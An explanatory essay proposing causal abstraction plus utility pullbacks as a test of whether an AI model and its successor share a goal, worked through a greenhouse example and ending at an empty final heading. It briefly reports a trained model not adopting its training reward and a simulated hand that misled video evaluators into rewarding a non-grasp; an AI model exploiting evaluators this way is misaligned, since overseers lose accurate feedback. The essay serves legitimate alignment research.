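# Causal abstraction as a test of whether two AI models have the same goal

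## What does it mean to ask whether two AI models have the same goal?

Causal abstraction is a theory that gives conditions under which a simple causal model of a system is faithful to a more detailed causal model of the same system. For example, the simple model might contain only a thermostat setting and a room temperature, while the detailed model also contains the boiler, pipes and air currents. The theory might be used to compare the goals of two AI models, such as a model and its successor.

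If two AI models describe the world in the same terms, we can in principle compare their goals by listing the possible outcomes and checking whether both models value them alike. But a successor may describe the world in more detail than its predecessor, or divide it into different categories. The predecessor's goal then involves things that are missing from the successor's description, and "the successor wants the same thing" has no clear meaning until someone translates outcomes from one description into the other. (Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis when it arises within a single agent whose own picture of the world changes.) The question is becoming practical because AI models now help build their successors. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's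 model research and development, under human supervision.

Nobody knows whether a translation always exists. In the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) asks whether two models that predict identically must have internal variables that translate into one another, or whether an alien mind could use concepts that ours cannot express. Levine cites John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on "natural latents" as a first answer. It gives conditions, tolerant of some approximation, under which the translation must exist.

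### A greenhouse with two descriptions

Suppose that two AI models manage the same greenhouse, one after the other. The predecessor represents the greenhouse as a heating dial H, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and a temperature T' that equals H. Its goal depends only on the temperature, and the best value is 1. The successor represents the greenhouse in more detail, as two heaters, H1 and H2, each either off (0) or on (1), and a temperature T that is their sum.

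| | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| What it can set | H = 0, 1 or 2 | H1 = 0 or 1, H2 = 0 or 1 |
| Temperature | T' = H | T = H1 + H2 |
| Number of heating settings | 3 | 4 |
| Value of each temperature | u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1, u(2) = 0.4 | the unknown |

The successor's picture has no "H = 1". Running either heater alone gives a temperature of 1, so one setting of the dial corresponds to two settings of the heaters. The successor might even care which heater runs, perhaps because one stands next to the seedlings. The predecessor can neither share nor reject that preference, because its picture doesn't distinguish between the heaters.

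In this example, the predecessor has the coarse (less detailed) causal model and the successor has the fine (more detailed) one. It could be the other way round, because a successor may drop distinctions that its predecessor made. The translation here is easy to guess (add up the heaters). With thousands of variables, a guess would need checking, and the check has to cover cause and effect.

### Causal models and interventions

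A causal model consists of variables, an equation that sets each variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background conditions, which are the factors the model does not explain. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) illustrates the definition with a system that recommends posts to a user. The posts influence the user's opinions, and both influence what the user clicks on. In the predecessor's greenhouse, the only background condition is where the gardener left the dial last night, and we assume that each of the three positions has probability 1/3. An outcome is one value for every variable, such as (H = 1, T' = 1) in the coarse model or (H1 = 1, H2 = 0, T = 1) in the fine one.

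An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, do(H = 2) sets the dial to 2 regardless of where the gardener left it, and the temperature changes to match. If someone instead opens a vent and hot air from the boiler room next door brings the temperature to 2, that is do(T' = 2). The dial doesn't move, so the outcome (H = 0, T' = 2) can occur, which never happens without an intervention.

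Observing something can therefore support different conclusions from causing it. In Levine's example, seeing smoke makes fire more likely, but switching on a smoke machine need not. For the same reason, matching predictions from passive observation are not enough to show that two AI models have the same goal.

To see how much can go wrong, take a third AI model that has the greenhouse backwards. In its picture H is a gauge which displays the temperature, so H = T', and the weather makes the temperature 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each. An onlooker could not tell this model's predictions from the predecessor's. Both predict that H and the temperature always agree, and both expect each value a third of the time. Now give both models the same values u and let them act:

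- The predecessor predicts that do(H = 1) will bring the temperature to 1, which is worth 1 to it, and it turns the dial to 1.
- For the backwards model, do(H = 1) amounts to pushing the needle of a gauge. The temperature stays with the weather, every setting of H is worth (0 + 1 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.47, and the model has no reason to prefer any of them.

So two agents with the same goal and identical passive predictions behave differently, and an observer judging by behaviour would probably conclude that the second one doesn't care about warmth. Agents choose by predicting the effects of their actions, and an action is an intervention, so their predictions about interventions have to match.

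All this assumes that an AI model has something like a causal model, and some theory supports that assumption. A thermostat doesn't need a causal model. Levine points out that if someone wires its output to an air conditioner, it will chill the room it was built to warm. An agent that kept succeeding through such rewirings would have to keep track of which mechanism does what. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this idea into a theorem, which Levine restates. The theorem concerns an agent that learns of each local change someone makes to its environment and always responds almost as well as the best possible policy would. For almost all decision problems of the kind the theorem covers, the agent's behaviour determines an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. The approximation becomes exact as the agent's responses become optimal.

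The theorem assumes that the agent's utility is known, and it does not establish how, or whether, the agent represents the causal model internally. It also covers only decisions that do not change the environmental variables that the utility depends on, so it does not apply even to the greenhouse, where turning the dial changes the temperature. A companion result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel shows that if an agent can handle a large enough family of goals that take several steps, its policy alone reveals how likely each action is to move the environment from one state to another.

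### Preferences and utilities

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from best to worst. The predecessor's ordering puts a mild greenhouse (temperature 1) first, a hot one (2) second and a cold one (0) last. An agent needs only a ranking when it knows for certain where each action will lead.

When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, a ranking of outcomes is not enough to specify a goal. A utility assigns a number to each outcome, as u does in the table, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities that the causal model gives after the intervention. Suppose the dial is sticking, and the predecessor can either have the hot setting for certain or try for the mild one, with an even chance that the heating fails and the greenhouse goes cold. The hot setting has a utility of 0.4 and the attempt has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 ×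 0 = 0.5, so the predecessor makes the attempt. A model that assigns 0 to cold, 1 to mild and 0.6 to hot ranks the three temperatures in the same order, but it would choose the hot setting, so it has a different goal.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a classical result that Levine also states, says when an agent's preferences fit this pattern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes, and it makes four demands:

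- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Its preferences do not run in circles.
- They do not flip abruptly under tiny changes of probability.
- They stay as they were when someone mixes the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both options.

An agent that meets these demands behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility. That utility is unique up to a positive affine change, that is, multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. For example, replacing u with 20u + 10 gives the three temperatures the values 10, 30 and 18. With the sticking dial, the heat is then worth 18 and the attempt 20, so the agent still chooses the attempt. Every other choice under risk also stays the same.

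So comparing the raw numbers of two utilities is pointless. But the 0.4 in the greenhouse example means that the predecessor is indifferent between a hot greenhouse for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of a mild one and a 60% chance of a cold one, and no positive affine change can alter that.

Two agents can agree about causes and still have different utilities. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, imagine one agent that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another that wants as few as possible. The two could agree on every cause and effect in the bicycle trade. If their utilities were variables in the causal model, those two variables would be linked by logic rather than by a mechanism, so Jørgensen and colleagues define a utility as a function of the model's variables, outside the causal graph. The greenhouse example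 follows that convention. Comparing two agents' goals therefore means comparing both their causal models and their utilities.

The expected-utility picture describes a real AI model only roughly. It assumes unlimited computing power, which Levine calls a serious drawback because no real agent can weigh every possible future exactly. Developers also can't simply infer a model's utility from how they trained it. Levine notes that a model trained to maximise some reward often does not adopt that reward as its effective utility, especially when it is used in an environment unlike the one it was trained in. A utility in the present sense is a description used to predict a model's choices, and it may predict them well or badly.

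### The proposed test

These pieces suggest a two-step test. The first step is to look for a translation from the fine model's outcomes and interventions to the coarse model's, such that both causal models predict the same results for every intervention that matters to the choices in question. The second is to use that translation to express the coarse utility in the fine model's terms. The two goals count as the same if the result differs from the fine model's own utility by no more than a positive affine transformation.

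In the greenhouse, the translation counts the heaters that are on. If an intervention switches the first heater on and keeps the second off, the fine model predicts a temperature of 1. The translated intervention is do(H = 1), and the coarse model also predicts 1. The models agree for the other three heater settings too. In some other cases, running the fine model and then abstracting gives a different result from abstracting first and then running the coarse model. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) measures the distance between these two results as an abstraction error.

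The utilities remain to be compared. Suppose the successor gives a cold greenhouse 10, a mild one 30 whichever heater is running, and a hot one 18. These values equal 20u + 10, so the successor has the predecessor's goal. If it gives the hot greenhouse 22 instead, the goals differ. The sticking dial would reveal the difference, because the successor would choose the hot greenhouse, worth 22, over an attempt worth 20.

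The parts of this test come from separate literatures. Work on causal abstraction supplies the method for matching causal models, and decision theory supplies the utilities and the rule for when two of them are equivalent. Writing on ontological crises covers how to carry a goal across a change of concepts. Running the test on trained neural networks would also require interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside them. No paper appears to state the whole test or try it on a model and its successor, so the combination should be read as a proposal.

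The closest published work seems to be by Jørgensen and colleagues. They observe that earlier research on causal abstraction deals with models that have no agents, and they extend the theory to models that do. But they ask a different question, which is when a group of agents counts as a single agent. One example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The actor picks the actions that the critic scores highest, while the critic adjusts its scores to predict a reward. Neither part maximises the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a coarser model, with one agent that does maximise the reward, is still a valid abstraction of the pair.

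They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their countries pollute. The coarse model treats each country as one agent with its own utility, and they tested how well it predicted pollution after the citizens' preferences changed. When the median vote decided, the coarse model's error was 0.142, against 1.248 for a baseline that predicts no change. When a citizen drawn at random decided, its error was 5.077, worse than the baseline's 4.645. Whether one coarse utility could replace many finer ones therefore depended on the voting rule. But the countries' utilities were fitted to reproduce what the citizens do. Fitting a successor's utility to its predecessor's in that way would assume the agreement that the test is supposed to check.

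## When does one causal model count as an abstraction of another?

The proposed test starts by translating between two causal models. To avoid assuming the answer, we have to justify that translation from the causal models alone, before looking at either utility. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) introduced the definition of an exact transformation, which later work builds on. It gives the conditions under which two models of the same system agree about the effects of interventions.

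### Exact transformations

Each model has a list of the interventions it covers, which need not include every conceivable one. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. If people can unscrew the bulbs but cannot reach the switch, the listed interventions are removing either bulb, removing both, and doing nothing.

The interventions on the list are also partially ordered. An intervention i comes before an intervention j if j sets every variable i sets, to the same values, and possibly sets others. Removing one bulb comes before removing both, because someone who has removed one can then remove the other without undoing anything. Doing nothing comes before every other intervention. Neither removing only the left bulb nor removing only the right bulb comes before the other.

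Two maps connect the models. The state map τ sends each outcome of the fine model to an outcome of the coarse model. The intervention map ω sends each intervention on the fine model's list to one on the coarse model's list. ω must reach every intervention on the coarse list and preserve the order, so if i comes before j, then ω(i) comes before ω(j) or equals it.

Write X for all the fine model's variables together and Y for all the coarse model's variables. The transformation is exact if, for every intervention i on the fine list,

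distribution of τ(X) under do(i) = distribution of Y under do(ω(i)).

This condition is interventional consistency. There are two routes from a fine intervention to a distribution over coarse outcomes. The first is to carry out the intervention in the fine model, which gives a distribution over fine outcomes, and then apply τ to that distribution. The second is to apply ω to the fine intervention to get a coarse one, and then carry that out in the coarse model. Mathematicians draw the two routes as paths between opposite corners of a square, and say that the square commutes when both give the same distribution.

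In the greenhouse, τ adds up the heaters and leaves the temperature alone, so τ(H1, H2, T) = (H1 + H2, T). The successor's model also needs background probabilities. Suppose that, in its picture, the night leaves both heaters off with probability 1/3, both on with probability 1/3, and each one running alone with probability 1/6. (The heaters can't be independent here. No pair of independent heaters gives the totals 0, 1 and 2 equal chances, and Rubenstein and colleagues allow linked background conditions.)

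| Intervention on the successor's model | Result after applying τ, as (H, T') | Intervention on the predecessor's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0), (1, 1) or (2, 2), 1/3 each | none | the same |
| do(H1 = 1, H2 = 0) | (1, 1) | do(H = 1) | (1, 1) |
| do(H1 = 0, H2 = 1) | (1, 1) | do(H = 1) | (1, 1) |
| do(T = 2) | (0, 2), (1, 2) or (2, 2), 1/3 each | do(T' = 2) | the same |
| do(H1 = 1) | (1, 1) or (2, 2), 1/2 each | no counterpart | |

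The two ways of running a single heater become the same coarse intervention and have the same effect, so merging them does no harm. But setting only H1 has no coarse translation. Under do(H1 = 1), the second heater's state still depends on the night, so the number of running heaters and the temperature both vary, with two possible results. Every coarse intervention fixes H or T' except doing nothing, which gives three equally likely results. The list of allowed interventions must therefore exclude do(H1 = 1).

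The successor's model allows 36 interventions. Sixteen of them set exactly one heater and have no counterpart in the predecessor's model. The other 20 map onto all 16 of the predecessor's interventions. The missing counterparts limit what we can learn about goals from a match. If the successor is deciding whether to switch on the first heater regardless of the second, it is considering an action that the predecessor could not have described, and the match between the two causal models does not cover that action.

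Rubenstein and colleagues use two small examples to show why the order condition is needed. In both, the distributions agree, and only the order condition exposes the problem. In greenhouse terms, suppose that exactly one heater runs every night. The untouched greenhouse then has the same distribution as it would under do(H = 1), so without the order condition ω could translate "nobody has done anything" as "somebody has set the dial to 1". Or suppose that the first heater is always on overnight and the second varies. Switching off the second heater leaves one running, which matches do(H = 1), and switching off both matches do(H = 0). In the successor's model, someone who has switched off the second heater can then switch off the first as well, but in the predecessor's model the corresponding interventions, do(H = 1) and do(H = 0), contradict each other.

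If one model is an exact transformation of a second, and the second of a third, then composing the two state maps gives an exact transformation from the third to the first. For example, an even older AI model might represent only whether the heating is on and whether the greenhouse is warm. The map from the predecessor's model counts 0 as off or cold, and both 1 and 2 as on or warm. It is exact if, in the oldest model, the heating is on two nights out of three. We then don't have to compare the successor with the oldest model separately. But every map in the chain has to run from a finer model to a coarser one. If a third generation dropped distinctions that the second had added, the maps would not combine into one that relates the third generation to the first.

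Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that some familiar simplifications are exact. A modeller can drop variables that affect nothing else and, if the model has no causal loops, variables that nobody intervenes on. A modeller can also replace a linear system that settles down over time with a model of its resting state, provided that the background influences stay constant and each intervention holds its variables fixed at every moment. A successor that represents the greenhouse minute by minute could therefore match a predecessor that represents only the final temperature, but opening a vent for ten minutes would have no counterpart in the predecessor's model. All of these results depend on the list of interventions, and a simplification that is exact for one list may not be exact for a longer one.

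### When merged settings have different effects

If the second heater is twice as powerful, then T = H1 + 2·H2 and the temperature can reach 3. Under the old τ, running either heater alone still translates to do(H = 1), but the first heater gives a temperature of 1 and the second gives a temperature of 2. A coarse model has only one distribution for do(H = 1), so it must be wrong about at least one of the heaters, whatever equation it uses for T'.

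Medical researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. As Rubenstein and colleagues explain, the total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the heart. Because the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind rises, no causal model with total cholesterol as its only cause could have reconciled the trials.

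A simple condition is sufficient for abstraction in linear models. Suppose a model has n causes and m effects, and each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus background noise. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that replacing the causes with their average and the effects with theirs is exact if each cause has the same total weight a across all the effects, and if interventions set all the causes together or all the effects together. The average effect is then a·n/m times the average cause, plus noise. (Their paper prints a/m, but the restatement by Beckers and Halpern includes the missing n.) The original greenhouse satisfies the condition because both heaters have weight 1. With the stronger heater, the weights are 1 and 2, so the condition fails.

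A different τ repairs the match. If τ(H1, H2, T) = (H1 + 2·H2, T), the coarse model has a dial with four positions, and T' = H holds again. But the predecessor's model has a dial with three positions. To recover that model, we can count every setting in which the second heater runs as H = 2, and count temperatures 2 and 3 both as T' = 2. Running the second heater alone and running both heaters then translate to do(H = 2), and both give T' = 2. With suitable background probabilities, this abstraction is also exact. So the same two models can fail under one τ and pass under another, and the τ that passes may do so by merging states that differ, as this one merges temperatures 2 and 3.

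Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim call the underlying requirement the abstract invariance condition. It allows fine settings to share a coarse value only if their effects look the same in the coarse model. In 2025 they proposed a looser notion, the projected abstraction, for maps that break the condition.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, describe another way to relax it. In a chain where A causes B and B causes C, values of B can be merged if they have the same effect on C, which is the invariance condition again. They can also be merged if A has no influence on how the probability divides among them. Suppose the gardener orders "one heater" and a controller tosses a coin to decide which. "One heater gives a temperature of 1 or 2, with equal chances" is then a correct coarse prediction, even though the heaters differ. It stops being correct if anyone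 overrides the coin. A successor that can pick the heater itself would override it, so the strict condition looks safer for comparing goals.

### Unrelated models that pass

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations are too easy to find, partly because the definition depends on the models' probabilities. Suppose the only allowed intervention in each of two models is doing nothing, and the background conditions of both are certain. Each model then has only one possible outcome, and a map τ that sends everything in one model to the other's outcome meets the definition. A greenhouse whose dial always sits at 1 would therefore be an exact transformation of a chess game that always ends in a draw, and vice versa.

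A freely chosen ω can even hide whether one variable affects another. Suppose a dial and a temperature can each be low (0) or high (1). In one model the dial controls the temperature, and in the other the two are unconnected. The listed interventions set only the dial in the connected model, and set both variables to the same value in the unconnected one. Let τ leave every outcome as it is, and let ω pair setting the dial to a value with setting both variables to that value. Paired interventions then lead to the same outcome, whatever the background conditions, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

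This second example, which follows one in Beckers and Halpern, is more worrying for a comparison of goals. As with the model that had the greenhouse backwards, two agents with the same goal would treat the dial differently. Their models satisfy the definition because each list leaves out the interventions that would reveal the disagreement.

The supposedly coarse model can also contain more than the fine one. Beckers and Halpern add a switch to a model that leaves the original equations in place when it is on and allows any equations when it is off. If τ maps every state of the original model to one where the switch is on, the enlarged model still counts as a transformation of the original.

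### From uniform to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern respond with a series of increasingly strict definitions. The first step up from the exact transformation is the uniform transformation, which requires that whatever probabilities the fine model's background conditions have, some probabilities for the coarse model make the transformation exact. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition that is easier to check. There must be a further map, from fine background conditions to coarse ones, under which the two routes around the square always end at the same outcome, not just the same distribution. In the original greenhouse, this map adds up last night's heater settings, so "first heater on, second off" becomes "dial left at 1".

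Uniformity catches differences that sit in cases of probability zero. Suppose that nobody touches the heating and that the double-strength heater never runs overnight. The rule T' = H then fits perfectly. Under the uniform definition we must also consider nights on which the strong heater does run, and the rule breaks. (Beckers and Halpern write that uniformity excludes their pair of unrelated models as well. With the constant τ of their example it doesn't seem to, since a constant map gives the same coarse outcome whatever the fine probabilities are. A later requirement does exclude it.)

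Uniformity is not enough for comparing two AI models, because it lets us choose the coarse model's probabilities, and the predecessor already has its own. Suppose the successor believes that each heater runs with probability 1/2, independently of the other. It then expects the totals 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, while the predecessor expects each with probability 1/3. They agree about the mechanism and about the result of every heater setting, but they disagree about how likely each total is when no one intervenes. We would have to check separately that the two models' own probabilities match.

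On the next rung, τ-abstraction, nobody gets to choose ω, because τ determines it. Take a fine intervention and collect every fine outcome compatible with it, letting the variables that it doesn't set take any values. Apply τ to all of them. If the result is exactly the set of coarse outcomes compatible with some coarse intervention, that intervention is the translation. Otherwise there is none. In the greenhouse:

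- do(H1 = 1, H2 = 0) is compatible with three outcomes, one for each temperature. They become all the coarse outcomes with H = 1, so the translation is do(H = 1).
- do(H1 = 1) is compatible with outcomes that have one heater running and outcomes that have two. They become the coarse outcomes with H = 1 or H = 2, and no coarse intervention allows exactly those.

This rule excludes the example of the dial that may or may not be connected. In that example, τ leaves every outcome unchanged, so "set the dial to 1" can only translate to itself and not to "set both to 1". A τ-abstraction also requires every coarse outcome to be the translation of at least one fine outcome. This excludes the master switch, because no fine outcome translates to "switch off". It also excludes the constant map between the greenhouse and the chess game.

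An ω derived by this rule can still fail. Beckers and Halpern consider an object with a mass, a height and a velocity, and a coarse model that contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, depending on the height and velocity, so the rule translates it as "no intervention". But if the height and velocity stay the same, a heavier object has more energy, so the two routes around the square give different energies. The abstraction works if the only allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting all three quantities at once.

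For a strong abstraction, we cannot choose a convenient list of interventions. The fine list must contain every intervention that has a translation, and those translations must cover every possible intervention on the coarse model. The original greenhouse qualifies because its 20 translatable interventions cover all 16 coarse ones. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels does not qualify if the coarse model records the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the picture, or 2,500 pixels, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. This means no intervention on the pixels can set one count while leaving the other completely free, and some coarse interventions have no counterpart.

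Constructive abstraction is the strictest of these notions. It is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable is computed from its own separate group of fine variables. Any leftover fine variables form a group with no counterpart in the coarse model. In the greenhouse, the heaters form the group for H, the temperature T forms the group for T', and no variables are left over. Beckers and Halpern expect this notion to be the most useful in practice. It helps us compare goals because we can identify which part of the successor's model plays the role of the predecessor's H.

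### Changing the variables

John Wentworth has objected that constructive abstraction cannot handle a change of variables, such as the step from particles to fluid densities. A particle model has a position and a velocity for each particle, while a fluid model has a density for each place. Any particle can be anywhere, so the density at each place depends on all the particles. The particles therefore can't be divided into separate groups that each determine one density.

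The objection matters here because a successor could well reorganise its predecessor's concepts in this way rather than just subdivide them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges the gap and notes that overlapping groups are typical inside neural networks. Its solution is to rewrite the fine model in new variables before grouping them. The paper calls this rewriting a bijective translation, meaning that each outcome in the old variables corresponds to exactly one in the new variables and vice versa, so no information is lost. We can find out what the rewritten model does by translating its state back into the old variables, applying the old equations, and translating the result into the new variables.

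Suppose the greenhouse has a vent at each end. The successor's model represents the two airflows, A and B, while the predecessor's represents the total flow, A + B, and the imbalance, A − B. Each of the predecessor's variables depends on both airflows, so constructive abstraction cannot relate the two models directly. But the total and the imbalance together determine A and B, so we can rewrite the successor's model in terms of the total and the imbalance, which makes the match trivial.

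Some interventions can't be made by fixing variables at values chosen in advance. Say we want to raise the total flow to 6 and leave the imbalance as it would have been. The right values for A and B depend on what the vents would otherwise have done. If they would have been at 3 and 1, we have to set them to 4 and 2. If they would have been at 1 and 1, we have to set them to 3 and 3. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduce interventionals, operations that replace a model's equations with new ones that can depend on the old ones.

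An unrestricted interventional could change a model in any way, so Geiger and colleagues use families of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions in two respects. Changes to different variables can be made in either order, and a later change to a variable overrides an earlier change to the same variable. Setting the total flow and setting the imbalance meet both conditions. "Swap on and off" does not, because applying it twice restores the original state. Geiger and colleagues prove that every bijective translation is an exact transformation when the interventionals behave in these two ways.

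One of their examples is a small model that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Between the inputs and the output, the model stores the inputs in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees, so each stored number mixes both of them. Rotating the coordinates back gives an equivalent model in which each stored number is one of the inputs.

Once a model is expressed in suitable variables, three operations are enough to carry out any grouping: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a variable. In the original greenhouse, we merge H1 and H2 into one variable with four values, then merge the two values in which exactly one heater runs. The second merge fails when one heater is stronger than the other.

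This answers only part of Wentworth's objection. To get from particles to densities, one could rewrite the particle model in terms of the densities plus whatever else it takes to recover each particle, and then drop the extra variables. The theory permits that, but it does not find the new variables, and it does not guarantee that the densities obey equations of their own once the rest is gone. The theorem also covers every bijection, however contorted, so the existence of some translation is weak evidence that two AI models share concepts. And the account leaves out probability, because Geiger and colleagues have neural networks in mind and treat them as deterministic. Anyone comparing AI models that have uncertain beliefs would have to put it back. (They also define a graded version, for models that match only approximately.)

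### What category theory changes

Englberger and Dhami restate these definitions in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes fit together, and Lorenz and Tull (2026) do the same a few months later in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. Both papers treat an abstraction as a natural transformation. This is a family of maps, here one for each coarse variable or group of variables, that makes a family of squares commute. The square from the beginning of this section is one of these squares. It follows almost immediately that abstractions compose, because commuting squares placed end to end form a larger commuting square.

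The more substantial change is in the direction of the intervention map. Lorenz and Tull distinguish upward abstractions, in which ω takes specific fine interventions to coarse ones, from downward abstractions, which start from the coarse model and work with variables instead of values. In the greenhouse, a downward abstraction sends "set H" to "set H1 and H2", and τ relates their values. This replaces four entries in ω, one for each heater setting. Any downward abstraction whose τ reaches every coarse value also gives an upward one. The downward version must hold for all values of the variables, so it can't be restricted to convenient combinations, such as a dial and a temperature that always have equal settings. Exact transformations count as upward abstractions, though Englberger and Dhami had left open whether their own framework could accommodate them.

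Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, given some minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. Englberger and Dhami claim to have counterexamples, in which two concepts lie along tilted directions, like the total flow and the imbalance of the vents. But these examples probably are not strong abstractions in the original sense. A strong abstraction needs an ordinary intervention on the fine model for each intervention on the coarse one, and fixing A, B or both cannot set the total flow while leaving the imbalance open. The examples seem to need interventionals, so the conjecture may still hold for ordinary interventions.

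Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter notion than constructive abstraction, which they call mechanism-level abstraction. The two models must agree about the results of interventions, and each mechanism of the coarse model must also match some arrangement of mechanisms in the fine one. They point out that the definition in Englberger and Dhami, once corrected, amounts to the same thing. The greenhouse meets the stricter condition because the equation T' = H matches T = H1 + H2 directly. It is an open question how many ordinary abstractions meet it. An agent chooses by the results of its actions, so the weaker agreement should be enough for comparing choices, as long as the list of interventions covers the actions in question. The stricter kind might matter if someone later replaced one of the heaters and we wanted to know which part of the predecessor's model to change.

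## How is a preference ordering carried from one model to the other?

Once a state map τ translates the successor's outcomes into the predecessor's terms, we can rank those outcomes by the predecessor's standards. To compare two fine outcomes x and y, we translate both and look up how the coarse ordering ranks the translations:

x is at least as good as y exactly when τ(x) is at least as good as τ(y).

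This ordering of the fine outcomes is the pullback of the coarse ordering. A utility pulls back in the same way. If u assigns a number to each coarse outcome, its pullback u∘τ assigns the number u(τ(x)) to the fine outcome x.

For example, suppose the first heater is on, the second is off and the temperature is 1. The state map turns this into (H = 1, T' = 1), which has a value of 1 for the predecessor, so the pullback gives the original outcome a value of 1 too. The value is the same if only the second heater is on. In general, the pullback gives the successor's outcomes a value of 0 if the greenhouse is cold, 1 if it is mild and 0.4 if it is hot, regardless of which heaters are on.

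A pullback always exists, because τ sends each fine outcome to exactly one coarse outcome. The pullback also has no cycles if the coarse ordering has none. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x in the pullback, then τ(x), τ(y) and τ(z) would form a cycle in the coarse ordering.

All of this holds even if τ is a bad translation. A map that swapped hot and cold would also produce a tidy utility, but the wrong one. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a real case of mistranslation. They model a human evaluator who values certain features of an AI system's behaviour, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The value of an episode is the sum of the values of its features, each weighted by how strongly it is present. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a simulated hand on video sometimes believed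 that it was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. They did value grasping, but they translated the video into features incorrectly.

### Carrying a fine utility to the coarse model

It is harder to go in the other direction and express the successor's own utility v in the predecessor's terms. A coarse outcome may correspond to several fine outcomes, which together form its fibre. If v assigns them different values, it doesn't determine a single value for the coarse outcome.

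The successor's model of the greenhouse has 12 outcomes (two settings for each heater and three temperatures), and the predecessor's has nine. Six of the coarse outcomes have one fine outcome in their fibre. The other three are those with H = 1, and each has two fine outcomes in its fibre, because either heater could be the one running. So v has a coarse equivalent only if it satisfies three equations:

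v(1, 0, T) = v(0, 1, T) for T = 0, 1 and 2.

If the successor assigns a mild greenhouse a utility of 30 when the first heater is running and 27 when the second is, the equation for T = 1 fails, and no utility on the predecessor's outcomes can reproduce that preference.

In general, a fine utility v equals w∘τ for some coarse utility w if and only if v is constant on every fibre. If v = w∘τ, two outcomes with the same translation must get the same value. Conversely, if v is constant on every fibre, we can define w(y) as the value v takes on the fibre of y. For orderings, the condition is that the agent is indifferent between any two outcomes in the same fibre.

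When the successor has the coarser model, it can share the predecessor's goal only if the predecessor didn't care about any of the distinctions the successor has dropped. For example, if the predecessor wanted the heater next to the seedlings to stay off, a successor that only counts heaters can't want the same thing.

### Why expected utilities agree

So far the pullback concerns outcomes, but agents choose between actions. This is where the match between the causal models comes in. If (τ, ω) is an exact transformation, then for every fine intervention i on the stated list,

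expected value of u(τ(X)) under do(i) = expected value of u(Y) under do(ω(i)).

Rubenstein and colleagues define exact transformations without reference to utilities, but the identity follows from their definition in three steps:

1. The left-hand side is a sum over fine outcomes x. Each term is the probability of x under do(i) multiplied by u(τ(x)).
2. All the outcomes in a fibre have the same u(τ(x)), so we can group the sum by fibre. It becomes a sum over coarse outcomes y, and each term is the probability that τ(X) = y under do(i) multiplied by u(y).
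3. By interventional consistency, the probability that τ(X) = y under do(i) equals the probability that Y = y under do(ω(i)). Substituting one for the other gives the right-hand side.

The first two steps work for any τ. Only the third needs the causal models to match.

When nobody touches the greenhouse, the expected value of the pullback is (1/3)(0) + (1/6)(1) + (1/6)(1) + (1/3)(0.4), or about 0.467, with one term for each heater setting. The predecessor's average over its three equally likely temperatures is the same. The results for the other heater settings are as follows.

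| Intervention on the successor's model | Expected value of u∘τ | Intervention on the predecessor's model | Expected value of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| doing nothing | 0.467 | doing nothing | 0.467 |
| do(H1 = 0, H2 = 0) | 0 | do(H = 0) | 0 |
| do(H1 = 1, H2 = 0) | 1 | do(H = 1) | 1 |
| do(H1 = 0, H2 = 1) | 1 | do(H = 1) | 1 |
| do(H1 = 1, H2 = 1) | 0.4 | do(H = 2) | 0.4 |
| do(H1 = 1) | 0.7 | no counterpart | |

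The ranking of interventions therefore pulls back along ω, just as the ranking of outcomes pulls back along τ. Under the pullback, intervention i is at least as good as intervention j exactly when ω(i) is at least as good as ω(j) under u. For instance, both models rank doing nothing slightly above full heating.

The identity also holds for gambles between interventions, because the expected value of a gamble is the weighted average of the expected values of its parts. If the successor has its own version of the sticking dial, a first heater that fails half the time, the pullback assigns 0.5 to the attempt to use it and 0.4 to the certain heat, as the predecessor did.

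The last row of the table is different because its value depends on probabilities that only the successor's model supplies. The pullback gives a value to every outcome that might follow do(H1 = 1). Mild and hot are equally likely, so the value of do(H1 = 1) is the average, 0.7. The predecessor's model has no counterpart to check those probabilities against.

The blog post *Extension & Universality* proposes a similar requirement for an agent that learns new concepts. It suggests that after a good change of concepts, carrying the agent's utility back to the old concepts should leave the best decision unchanged, but adds that this still needs to be made precise. The identity makes one version precise, provided that the new utility is constant on fibres and can be carried back.

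### The test in full

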